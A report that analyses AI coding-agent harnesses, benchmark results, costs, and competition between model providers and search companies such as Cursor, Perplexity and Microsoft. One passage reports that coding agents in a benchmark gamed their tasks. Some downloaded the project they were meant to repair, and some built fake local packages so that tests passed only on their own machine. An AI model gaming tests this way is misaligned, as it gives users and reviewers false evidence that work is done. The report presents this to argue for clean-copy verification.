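Cursor's agent harness has lasted better than its editor. When SpaceX renamed Cursor in November, it kept the harness, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credited for the product's popularity. According to AlternativeTo, SpaceX also put the harness in its separate terminal tool and rewrote the screen for managing agents.

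#### How unattended the agents are

By early 2026, agents working alone on cloud machines created 35% of the pull requests at Cursor. Agents wrote all of the company's code by then, so most of it presumably still came from agents that a person was supervising.

Cursor's own data from June 2026 shows how often customers' cloud agents produced code that someone accepted.

| Length of conversation | Opened a pull request | Share of those merged | Conversations that led to merged code |
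|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | About 33% | 67% | About 22% |
| 12 turns or more | Over 80% | 59% | Over 47% |

Conversations in which a person kept giving instructions were about twice as likely to end in accepted code. The extra instructions may not be the reason, since people may give up early on hopeless tasks, and some one-turn conversations may have been only questions. But the finding suggests that many users of "unattended" agents still guide them closely.

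Review becomes the constraint as developers run more agents. Suppose ten agents each finish one pull request an hour and a developer needs 15 minutes to check each one. The developer can check four an hour, so six more pile up every hour. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, called verification the biggest bottleneck in this way of working. Even Truell, Cursor's CEO, has warned customers about the risk of skipping it. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*, he said that software built by vibe coding, or accepting AI-written code without examining it, eventually starts to crumble.

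### Experiments that change the harness or the model

How much a company should invest in its harness depends on how much the harness adds to the model's performance. Researchers can measure this by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks, then running several models in one harness.

In the most careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs under identical conditions, which most earlier studies had not done. An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a difference between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two identical runs.

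The hardest set was 45 bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a public test, that human annotators expected to take more than an hour each. The results for three of the models are below, with commas separating repeated runs.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11, 10 | 24, 23 | 36, 37, 36 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 15, 13 | 21, 20 | 37 |
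| OpenCode | 11, 11 | 27, 27 | 38 |

Switching from Qwen to Claude Opus more than doubled the number of repairs in every harness, while the choice of harness usually made little difference. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning an identical setup, and switching models changed 26%.

The choice of harness matters for some models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 percentage points on the hard tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of easier tasks, apparently in part because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached its length limit. A company that tests its harness with one model therefore can't assume it will work equally well with the next.

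*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with three open-weight models, three harnesses and 642 tasks. GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst harness, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the harness explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. These shares would probably be larger with a wider range of models, because all three models solved at least 84% of the tasks in every harness.

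Harnesses differed more on office work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data or applying a company's expense policy. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses scored 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

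#### Larger gaps on public leaderboards

Public rankings suggest that the harness matters much more. *Position* (2026) lists success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 that differ by 20 points or more between harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model in OpenAI's Codex harness but lost to it in the OpenCode harness.

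Such gaps matter to anyone choosing between those exact products, but harness design is not their only cause. Teams that submit to a leaderboard choose their own settings, and a poor connection between the harness and the test can greatly lower a score. Liu and Han cite one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. When a single test compares many harnesses, the gap between the best and worst scores is also partly due to luck. Scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified have differed by as much as 6 points.

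#### Cost

The harness often affects cost more than the number of tasks solved. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Liu and Han found no detectable gain in the number solved with Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average attempt cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in the other two harnesses.

Part of the difference comes from text that the harness sends at every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall than Claude Code, taking an average of 141 steps compared with 104.

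On the tasks in Harness-Bench, an attempt cost $0.15 on average in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and $0.44 in another, Nanobot, which also scored lower. Yao and colleagues found that OpenCode used about a third more tokens than Goose. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reported that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this is probably a counting error. The paper's figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is too few for an agent that resends its instructions and history each turn.

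Even modest savings matter to a small company. If the three-person company that repairs failing tests used 10% fewer tokens without losing quality, it would save $4,400 a month and raise its $6,000 surplus by nearly three-quarters.

### Whether the gap shrinks with stronger models

On ordinary bug repairs, a complex harness adds less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published SWE-bench Verified results and found that the harness OpenHands beat the simpler mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. In the paper's own tests on 300 repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest, and was 0.6 points with the newest DeepSeek model. Chance could explain much of the change in these tests, but the published results show the same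 pattern.

The pattern reversed for open-ended work. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, in which an agent must recreate a whole program. Weaker models did not consistently score higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models scored 7 to 9 points higher. A complex harness offers more tools and more ways to divide the work, but only capable models seem able to use them well.

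The researchers added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which helped. A *subagent* is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of a task.

| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the conversation | −4.9 | −3.9 |
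| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Using Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

Both models did best in Anthropic's harness, although Anthropic trained neither of them. A few well-chosen components gave them most of the same gain. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may differ in products that leave it on.

Shortening the conversation is a useful feature that can become harmful. It reduced the text sent to the two models by 54% and 77%, but probably also removed requirements they needed later. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a benefit for a model that could take in only 20,480 tokens at once. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. A company that built such a feature for an early model should therefore test it again once models can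 take in more text.

Yao and colleagues found that the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses. But a smaller gap in average scores can hide failures that matter to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average in their test, yet the share of tasks it completed in full differed by 9 percentage points between harnesses.

### The argument that model providers will absorb coding products

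Some investors and developers expect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to take over the market that Cursor helped create. Their argument has three premises:

1. Abilities move from the harness into the model, so there is less for a product company to add.
2. Providers train each model together with their own harness, so the model works best there.
3. Providers pay less for computing, so they can charge less for the same work.

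#### Abilities move into the model

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes resets that its engineers built into one of their agents because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it ran out of room for text. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became "dead weight". Anthropic also tested how well its models summarised their own work during long web searches. With the same setup, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43%, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

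Anthropic has a commercial interest in advising customers to rely on the model, but Liu and Han's results support the advice. They removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell, which runs commands, in another. In a third, they used a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. Claude Opus 5's score changed by at most one task out of 45 in each test.

The best objection is that a better model still doesn't know a particular company's rules or what its customers will tolerate. It can't tell from the code alone that the accountants want tax rounded on each item rather than on the total. On one expense-policy task in Yao and colleagues' test, 64 of 70 runs got the main decisions right, but 21 left out an exception that applied. Product companies can collect such rules and check each result against them. But the rules belong to the customer, who can also give Claude Code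 access to them, so they protect a product company only if it keeps them current and enforces them.

Review and security offer more protection, because capable agents find more ways around a test. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 runs it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. Some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one on their own machine. The tests passed on that machine but failed on a clean copy of the project. A product that repeats every test on a clean copy would catch this, whichever model wrote the code.

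Model providers can build such checks too. Claude Code already has a mode in which a second Claude model judges whether a command is safe to run. Some customers may still prefer a reviewer from another company, for the same reason firms hire outside auditors.

#### Providers train model and harness together

Older results support this premise. GPT-5 scored 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in OpenAI's own Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

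Newer models seem to depend less on their makers' tools. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 95% of 391 tasks in Claude Code and 93% in each of the other two harnesses, a gap that chance could explain. In Harness-Bench, none of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models did best in Codex on general tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 69.8 in Codex and 73.1 in OpenClaw. But on a smaller set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, two of the three did best in Codex.

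Choice among models is therefore a strong objection, because if a provider's own harness adds about two points, customers can gain more by switching to a better model when another company releases one. Claude Code officially offers only Claude, while Amplifying lists models from six developers in Cursor. Cursor has to adjust its harness for each model to make that choice worthwhile. Yao and colleagues found that picking the best harness for each model, instead of using one for all models, raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points.

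But a customer who wants a choice of models can get it without paying Cursor, because OpenCode is free and connects to many models.

#### Providers have lower costs

Garfinkle described Cursor as paying retail for models that Anthropic gets wholesale. This gives Anthropic an advantage when both companies sell the same work on the same Claude model, but it matters less when the customer accepts a different model. Amplifying estimates that a test task costs $4.62 with Claude Code running Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and $0.07 with Cursor running Composer 2.5, both at API prices. Claude Code scored 77.2 on the index and Cursor 62.9, so the cheaper option is attractive mainly for routine work. Anthropic's subscriptions also narrow the gap, since a $20 plan costs about as much as four such tasks at API prices.

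Open-source harnesses weaken the premise further by letting customers connect whichever model is cheapest. Constantin reported that companies had cut their coding bills by as much as 97% this way. Customers who saved that much probably also moved to a cheaper model, because the biggest difference Liu and Han found between harnesses for one model was about fourfold, a saving of 75%.

Open-source harnesses limit what both Anthropic and Cursor can charge. A company that leaves Claude Code for OpenCode is no more likely to buy a Cursor subscription. A product company like Cursor has to offer something beyond the harness, such as support, administration or a review system that works for hundreds of developers.

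#### Providers' attention

The argument also assumes that providers will keep putting effort into coding tools. They have many other uses for their staff and chips, so a product company might survive by doing unglamorous work that a provider neglects. This is the weakest of the objections, because coding is one of the providers' best markets. Amplifying lists more security certifications for Claude Code than for Cursor, and says that customers can run Claude Code in a private cloud while Cursor is cloud-only. Product companies are safer in small specialised markets, such as software for testing lift controllers, because a provider like Anthropic is unlikely to put much engineering time into them.

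Together, the premises make it likely that providers will win most customers who want one good agent running on one family of models. They are less relevant to customers who want to combine several providers' models or have someone else check the results. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, doesn't expect a single winner either, and told Garfinkle that the market was "a winner-take-some, or a winner-take-most".

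### Which tools developers use

If providers are absorbing the market, usage should be moving to their tools. Amplifying has gathered public figures for two of the largest products.

| Measure | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes to public code on GitHub | 12.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Pull requests opened on GitHub | 4.2 million | 614,000, from its background agent only |
| Annualised revenue | Over $2.5 billion | $4 billion |

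The GitHub figures overstate Claude Code's lead. They count only work that carries the tool's name, and developers who use Cursor as an editor may save their work under their own names. They also leave out private code, where Cursor is strong. Cursor says its customers use it to write 150 million lines of business code a day. The revenue figures don't show which product is ahead, because Claude Code's dates from February 2026 and Cursor's is more recent.

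None of these figures comes from a representative survey of developers, and the companies supplied some of them. For Fortune's reporting, Garfinkle spoke to only six developers and founders, all of whom used some combination of Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and other tools. If that is common, a developer who starts using Claude Code may not cancel Cursor, and both companies can truthfully report growth. A product company can learn more by checking its own records to see whether customers who connect a second tool send it less work six months later.

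### A test for each planned feature

Before building a feature, a product company should ask whether a better model would make it more valuable or unnecessary.

| Feature | Effect of a better model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for one model's bad habit | Unnecessary | The next model may not have the habit |
| Shortening long conversations | Less valuable, or harmful | Models can take in more text and summarise it themselves |
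| Asking the user to pick files | Mostly unnecessary | Agents can search the project |
| Subagents for one kind of large task | More valuable for now | Strong models make better use of them |
| Tests on a clean copy | More valuable | Capable agents find more ways to pass without solving the task |
| Approval before deleting data or paying money | More valuable | Agents do more without supervision |
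| A screen for reviewing many pull requests | More valuable | Agents produce more code than people can read |

Some features are worth building even if a better model will later make them unnecessary. Truell told Garfinkle that Cursor had always expected the best solution to change every six months to a year. Suppose a fix for a recurring fault in a model's output takes three weeks of work, at $2,000 a week, and saves $2,000 a month in tokens. It would pay for itself in three months, so it is worth building. If it saved only $500 a month, it would take a year to pay for itself, and the company should probably wait for a better model.

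The three-person company should repeat the test on existing features whenever it adopts a new model. It could run its 200 saved repair jobs twice with a feature switched on and twice with it off, which would cost $704 at $0.88 per repair. Comparing the two runs with the same setting would show how much the results vary by chance.

Two hundred jobs are too few to detect a small effect, just as they are when the company compares two models. Liu and Han calculated that even with 445 tasks, single runs would detect a difference of about 5 points only four times out of five. Cost is easier to measure. If the feature adds 10% to the token bill without visibly changing the repairs, the company is paying $4,400 a month for it and should remove it.

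## Running a search product that buys both models and a web index

A coding agent works mostly on files its customer already has, so the main thing it needs from an outside supplier is the model. A search product also needs pages from the web, and few companies have an index good enough to supply them. Google and Microsoft, which own the two best-known indexes, both sell AI search, and so do the leading model providers. A search company may therefore compete with both its model supplier and its index supplier.

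### How an answer is made

Suppose someone asks, "Did the Fed cut rates this week, and should I still fix my mortgage?" This is a poor search query because it depends on the date and contains two questions. The model might rewrite it as two queries, one for the Federal Reserve's December 2026 decision and one for current mortgage rates, a step engineers call *fan-out*.

The search engine then has to find a few hundred candidates among billions of pages in a fraction of a second. It looks for matching words, and it uses embeddings like the ones Cursor uses to find code to look for similar meanings. Comparing the query with every embedding would take too long, so the engine searches only the most promising parts of the collection. Microsoft uses DiskANN for this in Web IQ, a search service for AI systems that it announced in June 2026. DiskANN keeps embeddings on disk, so the index can be far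 larger than a computer's memory.

Next, a ranking model sorts the candidates by relevance, freshness and reliability. The exact order matters less for agents than for human readers, who seldom look past the first few links. In Search Engine Land's *Microsoft releases Web IQ, powered by Bing*, Jordi Ribas, who runs search at Microsoft, says that agents mainly need the right information extracted from the documents and delivered quickly. Web IQ therefore returns passages instead of whole pages.

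The harness numbers the passages so the model can cite them in its answer, and then turns the numbers into links. If the passages cover the Fed's decision but not mortgage rates, the model searches again. Microsoft reports that 95% of Web IQ searches take less than 165 milliseconds, about 2.5 times as fast as the next best service in its own tests. Five searches in a row would take about 0.8 seconds at that speed and 2 seconds on the slower service.

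A search product may cite a page that its model hasn't read. Perplexity executives told VentureBeat that the company may get a summary of an article from another source and still link to the original (*Perplexity launches Computer AI agent that coordinates 19 models*). The link sends readers to the publisher, but those who follow it may find that the summary left out a condition or got a number wrong.

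### What one answer costs

Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* lists a price of $14 per 1,000 searches, or 1.4 cents each. Suppose the mortgage question needs two searches, and each returns ten passages of 3,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, the model has to read 15,000 tokens of passages. Instructions and the rewriting step bring the total to 17,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, at the list prices given earlier, the answer costs

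```
searches:  2 × $0.014                  = $0.028
input:     17,000 × $2 per million     = $0.034
output:    600 × $10 per million       = $0.006
total                                  = $0.068
```

The next table shows the same calculation for a cheaper and a more expensive model, and for two other search prices. Microsoft charged $6 per 1,000 searches on one tier of its old search API and $35 for Grounding with Bing in 2025.

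| Model | Tokens only | With searches at $6 | With searches at $14 | With searches at $35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.002 | $0.014 | $0.030 | $0.072 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.040 | $0.052 | $0.068 | $0.110 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.200 | $0.212 | $0.228 | $0.270 |

With Haiku, the searches cost 14 times as much as the tokens at today's Bing price. A subscriber who asks ten questions a day would cost the company about $9 a month, of which $8.40 would go to the owner of the index. A company that answers simple questions with a cheap model should negotiate its search price first. With Astra, searches make up only 12% of the cost, so the choice of model matters far more than the search price.

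The amount of text each search returns can matter as much as either price. Microsoft's tests ranged from 10 results of 3,000 characters each (about 7,500 tokens) to 20 results of 20,000 characters each (about 100,000 tokens). Reading the results of one search with Sonnet would cost $0.015 at the low end and $0.20 at the high end. A search service that charges twice as much but returns only the relevant passages may therefore cost less overall.

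Research reports cost much more than short answers. One that used 40 searches, 300,000 tokens of passages and 10,000 tokens of output would cost about $1.26 on Sonnet, even if the model read everything only once. Twenty reports would come to $25, more than a $20 subscription. This may help explain why Perplexity cut some subscribers from roughly 500 research queries a day to as few as 20 a month, as VentureBeat reported.

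### Where a web index comes from

For years, a small company that wanted web results usually bought them from Bing. Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* explains that Google didn't offer its results through an API, and that even DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine, used Bing's.

Microsoft had already shown how quickly a supplier could change its terms. In February 2023, as AI search was taking off, it announced increases of up to tenfold in its ordinary Bing search API prices. The price for use with large language models rose immediately from $28 to $200 per 1,000 searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Search APIs Price Going Up 10x* (2023). At that rate, the two searches for the mortgage question would have cost 40 cents.

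On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would shut down the Bing Search APIs on 11 August. Microsoft's *Bing Search API retirement* directed customers to Grounding with Bing, which works only inside Microsoft's own AI services. PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025) reported that customers would no longer see the raw results, only an answer that a model had written from them, with links. A company that did its own ranking, or ran its own model elsewhere, couldn't use the replacement.

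Bing's customers got 91 days' notice, longer than Cursor got from OpenAI, but switching was harder for them because no other index of similar size was on general sale. A coding company can usually find a comparable model from another provider. Large customers may have fared better. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* relayed reports that the shutdown wouldn't affect DuckDuckGo and others like it.

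Microsoft has since cut the price of Grounding with Bing from $35 to $14, but it still limits the service to its own products. Web IQ would suit an independent search company better because it returns the evidence itself, but its customers at launch were ChatGPT, Microsoft's own Copilot and other large AI services. Other companies could only register their interest, and Search Engine Journal found no announced price or date for general availability, so Microsoft still chooses which AI companies can build on its index.

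#### Independent suppliers

Brave and Exa run their own web indexes, so they don't need Google's or Microsoft's permission to serve their customers. They can still raise their prices or close.

Tavily, which sells search to developers of AI agents, was in a weaker position because it didn't own the index its product relied on. When the Bing APIs closed, it had to move traffic to other sources, renegotiate or find a replacement, according to Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*. A customer that had chosen Tavily to avoid depending on Microsoft would still have been exposed to Microsoft's decision. Buyers should ask a search supplier whose index it uses and what happens if that index becomes unavailable.

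Other suppliers copy results from Google's pages. In December 2025, Google sued one of them, SerpApi, which collects Google results automatically and sells them through an API. Google alleged that SerpApi violated US copyright law by getting around Google's technical protections. SerpApi argued that it provides only what anyone can see in a browser. A search product that relies on such results could lose them because of a lawsuit to which it is not a party.

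A company can also build its own index, which replaces a price per search with the fixed cost of crawling, storing and ranking pages. Suppose a service has 100 million monthly users and answers ten questions a month for each, with two searches per answer. At $0.014 a search, it would pay $28 million a month, or $336 million a year, which would be a good reason to build an index. It would also need about 67 million searches a day, while Grounding with Bing allows one million.

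### The Google search case

A US court has ordered Google to help rivals overcome this obstacle, but companies can't yet base their plans on the order. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) set out what Google must do, after rejecting more severe proposals.

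| Duty | What a search company could gain |
|---|---|
| Disclose information about the search index | Cheaper crawling, because it would know which pages exist and which to skip |
| Share certain data about users' searches | Better ranking |
| Supply search results and text ads to rivals | A working product before its own index is ready, and some income from ads |
| Stop making exclusive distribution deals | A chance to appear on phones and in browsers |

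Particle.news's *Google Seeks Stay of Court-Ordered Search Data Sharing* says the index information includes page addresses, the first and last times Google visited each page, and scores for quality and spam. A rival could use these to avoid low-quality pages and spam and to decide how often to revisit a page. But it would still have to fetch the pages itself, and some publishers block crawlers other than Google's.

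The duties last six years and were due to take effect 180 days after the judgment, around the middle of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. Google appealed in January and asked Mehta to suspend data sharing and the supply of results during the appeal. Google argued that disclosure could hurt advertisers and threaten users' privacy, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. The government opposed the request. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reported in May that the duties remained in force during the appeal, but a company should check the court record before relying on that.

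The government has appealed too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), dated 21 October, notes that the court had not yet scheduled oral argument, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Data sharing also depends on a committee of technical experts that must help establish privacy protections. In *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argues that the duties will need expert monitoring over time to work.

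The ban on exclusive deals may help search companies sooner, because Google didn't include it in its request for a pause. The ban covers Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. A phone maker can offer Perplexity alongside Google before anyone has designed a secure way to transfer data.

### Perplexity

Perplexity started in 2022 by taking the top results from Bing and having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise them with citations, according to Sacra's *Perplexity*. This let it launch quickly without its own crawler, index or model. It later post-trained open-weight models from Mistral and Meta to write its summaries, and it sells models of this kind under the name Sonar.

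By February 2026, Perplexity had stopped using Google's and Bing's APIs, ran its own search infrastructure, and sold access to its index. Perplexity executives told VentureBeat that four of the seven largest American technology companies were using its search API in their products. If so, some far richer companies found its results good enough to buy, though large companies often try several suppliers at once.

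#### After ChatGPT, Claude and Google added search

Perplexity's original product, cited answers, became easier to copy once model providers connected their chatbots to the web. ChatGPT got a search function in October 2024, Claude followed in March 2025, and Google began putting AI answers above its ordinary results. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT now needs a reason to pay another $20 a month for Perplexity.

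Perplexity responded by moving towards products that act for the user. In July 2025 it released Comet, a browser that can shop or send emails on command. In February 2026 it launched Computer, an agent that divides a large task among 19 models. Asplund's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* describes the company as having given up on advertising and the mass market to bet everything on Computer.

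At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 planned the work and wrote code, Gemini did deep research, Grok handled small tasks where speed mattered, and GPT-5.2 searched widely and recalled long texts. Perplexity also ran Chinese open-weight models in its own US data centres, after further training to remove what executives called "state-infused propaganda".

The bet depends on models remaining good at different things. Perplexity's evidence is that two models handled more than 90% of its business customers' tasks in January 2025, while no model handled more than 25% in December. But Perplexity's router partly caused this change, so the figures don't show how many customers would have noticed if one good model had done everything. Semafor's *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent* called it a big risk that models could become interchangeable, because users would then have little reason to pay for a service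 that switches between them.

Spreading traffic across suppliers gives Perplexity some protection against losing one, but less than the 25% figure suggests. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, Computer would lose the model that plans its tasks, even if Claude handled only a small share of requests. Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that competes with Computer. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has said that he isn't worried and that Anthropic and Google congratulated him on the launch. This is weak reassurance, since Cursor was also on good terms with Anthropic before Claude Code took its customers.

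#### Money and suppliers in late 2026

Perplexity's revenue has grown quickly since it launched Computer. Sacra estimates its run-rate revenue at $232 million at the end of 2025. The Financial Times' *Perplexity monthly revenue jumps 50% in pivot from search to AI agents* put it above $450 million in March 2026, and Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation* (2026) put it above $750 million in August. On 17 November, 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026) reported that Srinivas said it had just passed $1 billion.

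Part of this comes from usage charges. Subscribers to the $200 plan get a monthly allowance of credits and pay for anything more. The Financial Times warned that usage income varies more than subscription income, which makes the run-rate figures less reliable. In April it described Perplexity as loss-making, two months after Srinivas told reporters its margins were healthy. The company could have healthy margins and still lose money if its revenue covers the direct costs of its sales but not the added costs of staff, marketing and free users.

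In January 2026 Perplexity agreed to a three-year, $750 million deal with Microsoft that gives it access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Split evenly, the deal would cost $250 million a year, more than Sacra's estimate of Perplexity's run-rate revenue at the time. At $1 billion in run-rate revenue, it would take up a quarter. Perplexity, which had previously depended on Microsoft for a search index, came to depend on it for much of its access to models.

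Nvidia may offer a way to reduce that dependence. In August it was discussing an investment that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation*. Nvidia also develops the open Nemotron models with partners including Perplexity. 虎嗅网's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026) argued that moving to these models would make Perplexity more secure, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supply it and compete with it. Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips, so it has less reason than they do to take Perplexity's customers. But Nemotron would have to be good enough to replace Claude in the hardest part of Computer's work.

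Srinivas now thinks Perplexity could list its shares as early as 2027 (Dobler, 2026, *Srinivas*). Investors would then see how much it pays for models and how much its index costs to run, neither of which outsiders can calculate from its revenue.

#### Websites as a third supplier

A search product needs websites to let it read their pages, and an agent needs them to let it act. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as automated. Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the person using it. A judge ordered Comet to stay off Amazon for the time being, but an appeals court temporarily paused the order.

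Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so it is in a similar position to a model provider with a first-party product. It can also reasonably argue that a shop needs to know whether a person or a program is buying. Perplexity also faces copyright suits from publishers, including The New York Times and Dow Jones. Neither a second model supplier nor its own index would help Perplexity if it lost these cases.

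### When model providers buy search results

Model providers are also customers in this market, sometimes of much smaller firms.

| Buyer | Supplier of search results | What limits the supplier's power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Brave, as of March 2025 | Other indexes are on sale, and Anthropic is reportedly building one |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, for some ChatGPT answers | OpenAI is building an index |
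| Four very large technology companies | Perplexity | They can afford to build or to pay several suppliers |
| Cursor | Exa | Web search is a small part of a coding product |

A small index company in this position has the same problem as a coding company with a large model provider. Suppose it earns $30 million of its $50 million in revenue from one chatbot maker. If the chatbot maker finishes its own index, the index company loses 60% of its sales, while the chatbot's users may notice nothing. The index company should use the income from that customer to win others while the contract lasts.

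Microsoft is in a stronger position with OpenAI because few companies could replace its index quickly. It also competes with ChatGPT through Copilot, so OpenAI has reason to keep several sources, and OpenAI was reportedly a SerpApi customer too. In Anthropic's case, the supplier is the smaller company and depends more on its customer than the customer depends on it.

A supplier also learns less from selling search results than from using them in its own product. In its own product, Perplexity can see which passages its ranking chose and which ones the model used in the answer, then rank similar passages higher next time. Executives argued that Exa can't do this because it has no consumer product. By the same reasoning, Perplexity learns less from searches it sells to other companies, since their models write the answers elsewhere.

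### Search inside a company

Glean sells search over a business's own documents, messages and tickets, using models from several providers. It needs access to the programs where its customers keep their data rather than a web index, so it depends on the makers of those programs the way a web search product depends on the owner of its index.

In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its API terms. Outside apps could no longer keep lasting copies of messages or build an index from them, though they could still send Slack a query when a user asked a question. Slack presented the change as a safeguard for customers' data. Glean told its customers that the change would hamper their use of their own data with the AI product they had chosen. Salesforce also sells AI search and agents, so it stood to gain from the new terms.

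The difference matters when an answer is spread across several programs. With its own index, Glean can rank a Slack message, a contract and a support ticket together. If it queries Slack live instead, it has to combine whatever Slack's search returns with results from the other programs. Slack also limited new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one message-history request a minute, with 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying ten million messages would take more than 15 months.

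Unlike web publishers, the businesses in this case pay the company that restricts access. Before renewing its contract, a large customer can ask Slack for the right to use its own messages in outside search tools. Glean is more likely to get access through its customers' contracts with Slack than through its own.

### Search and coding compared

| | Coding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | The strongest models | A large, fresh index |
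| Main owners | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX | Google and Microsoft |
| What the customer supplies | The code and the tests | Only the question |
| What makes leaving harder | Team settings, reviews and contracts | Habit and default settings |
| Usual source of money | Employers | Advertisers, or a minority who subscribe |

For ordinary questions, a search company can choose from more models than a coding company can, because summarising ten good passages is easier than repairing a large program. A cheap or open-weight model is often good enough. But no model can make up for a page missing from the index. Several companies sell strong coding models to almost anyone, while Google and Microsoft still restrict the use of their indexes.

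Search users can also leave more easily, because they only have to type the next question somewhere else. Perplexity's experience in India suggests that some stay anyway. Airtel, a mobile operator, gave its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, and monthly users rose from about 2.6 million to a peak of 22 million in October 2025. Airtel closed the offer to new users in January 2026, and the first free years ran out that summer. Sacra puts the July figure at nearly 14 million, down more than a third from the peak but still five times the level before the offer. Some of those users still had free months left, so the July figure is better evidence of habit than of willingness to pay.

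The biggest difference is how much customers pay. Cursor charges businesses at least $30 a month per developer, which employers can compare with a salary. Perplexity's $1 billion annual revenue run rate, divided among its 100 million monthly users, comes to about 83 cents per user per month. At the $0.068 per answer calculated earlier, that would pay for 12 answers, before any other costs.

Advertising could fill the gap. Sacra's figures for Google, $260 billion a year in search advertising and 8.5 billion searches a day, work out to about eight cents per search, enough to cover the cost of an answer from Sonnet. But advertisers pay most for searches like "pizza near me", and Perplexity attracts longer questions that are worth less to advertisers. Perplexity also rejects ads because it believes they would make users doubt its answers.

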